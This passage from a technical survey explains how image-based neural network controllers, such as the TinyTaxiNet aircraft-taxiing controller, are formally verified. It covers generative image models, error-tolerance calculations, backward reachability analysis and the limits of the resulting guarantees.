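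A verifier needs a formula for the images that the camera could produce in each state, but no such formula exists. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, call this a central challenge in verifying aircraft landing. For taxiing, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained an image generator on pictures from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the position, the heading and two extra numbers that account for the differences between images taken in the same state. Joining the generator to TinyTaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and a verifier can bound its outputs over small boxes of inputs. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, describe two simplifications that made this tractable: reducing the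 images from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones, and replacing the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's starting positions and headings into a 128 by 128 grid and verified the loop from each cell. No controller could make every cell safe, because an aircraft that starts at the runway's edge and points outwards leaves the runway at once. Earlier researchers had searched for failures instead, and found noise sequences that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies TaxiNet, a related network from an experimental Boeing system. The paper models the loop as a Markov chain, in which the aircraft moves randomly between a few discrete positions, so it gives probabilities of failure instead of guarantees.

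### Working back from the runway's edge

One can also start from the safety requirement and ask how large an estimation error the loop tolerates. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, list the aircraft's equations. It moves at 5 metres a second, and each degree of steering turns it by about one degree a second. (They give the heading in radians, but the steering gains make sense only in degrees.) For small angles, with errors $d_p$ in metres and $d_\theta$ in degrees, the position obeys

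$$\ddot p+0.44\,\dot p+0.065\,p=-0.065\,(d_p+0.59\,d_\theta).$$

A heading error of one degree thus counts as much as a position error of 0.59 metres. The amplification factor for the combined error $d_p+0.59\,d_\theta$ is about 1.01. The equation treats the steering as continuous, but the benchmark updates it once a second. This difference changes the factor by less than 1%.

An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points along it will therefore stay on the runway if the combined error never exceeds $10/1.01$, or about 9.9 metres. If it starts 9 metres from the centreline and points 10 degrees outwards, the limit with continuous steering is about 7 metres.

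These limits are generous because the requirement is weak. If the aircraft points 5 degrees outwards and a useless network always reports "on the centreline, pointing straight", the combined error stays below 9.9 metres until the aircraft is about 7 metres from the centreline. Keeping the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline would need a combined error below 0.99 metres. In either case, the bound must hold for every image the camera can produce along the way, so the analysis still needs an image model.

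For plants that are too nonlinear for this calculation, *backward analysis* starts from the unsafe states and computes a set that contains every state from which the loop could reach them. Starting states outside that set are safe. Akinwande and colleagues used it on a car that must brake before an obstacle using 32 by 32 pixel camera images. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells of starting states undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them by backward analysis, and found a starting state that leads to failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

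More accurate perception can be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues spent 10 processor-hours on verification with each of three perception networks for colour images. They verified 120 cells with the smallest network, which had a mean distance error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 with the largest, which had an error of 0.17 metres.

### Where the guarantees stop

Every proof with Yang and colleagues' method assumes that $f$ and $h$ describe the plant and the sensor exactly, with no disturbances or sensor noise. Only the starting state and its estimate are uncertain. This is a strong assumption, because Doyle's LQG loop became unstable after a gain error of little more than 1%. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes it by requiring $V$ to fall under every disturbance up to a state-dependent limit, but its controller measures the full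 state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) learns a controller from recorded data and then verifies it, using the example of a levitated iron ball, a plant with three states.

The guarantees also hold only inside the certified region. If a disturbance pushes the state out of it, the loop may well recover, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run in finite precision, so a result close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

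When a network takes camera images as input, the proof applies to a model of those images. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the taxiing generator with a model that also takes physical quantities such as lighting as inputs. It had a fifth of the parameters and reproduced unseen images better, but its average pixel error was only about 10% lower. They trained and tested it only on simulated images, and no theorem relates its images to a real camera's. The proof does not cover the network's behaviour on a real image that the model cannot produce, such as one with a patch of snow over the centreline.
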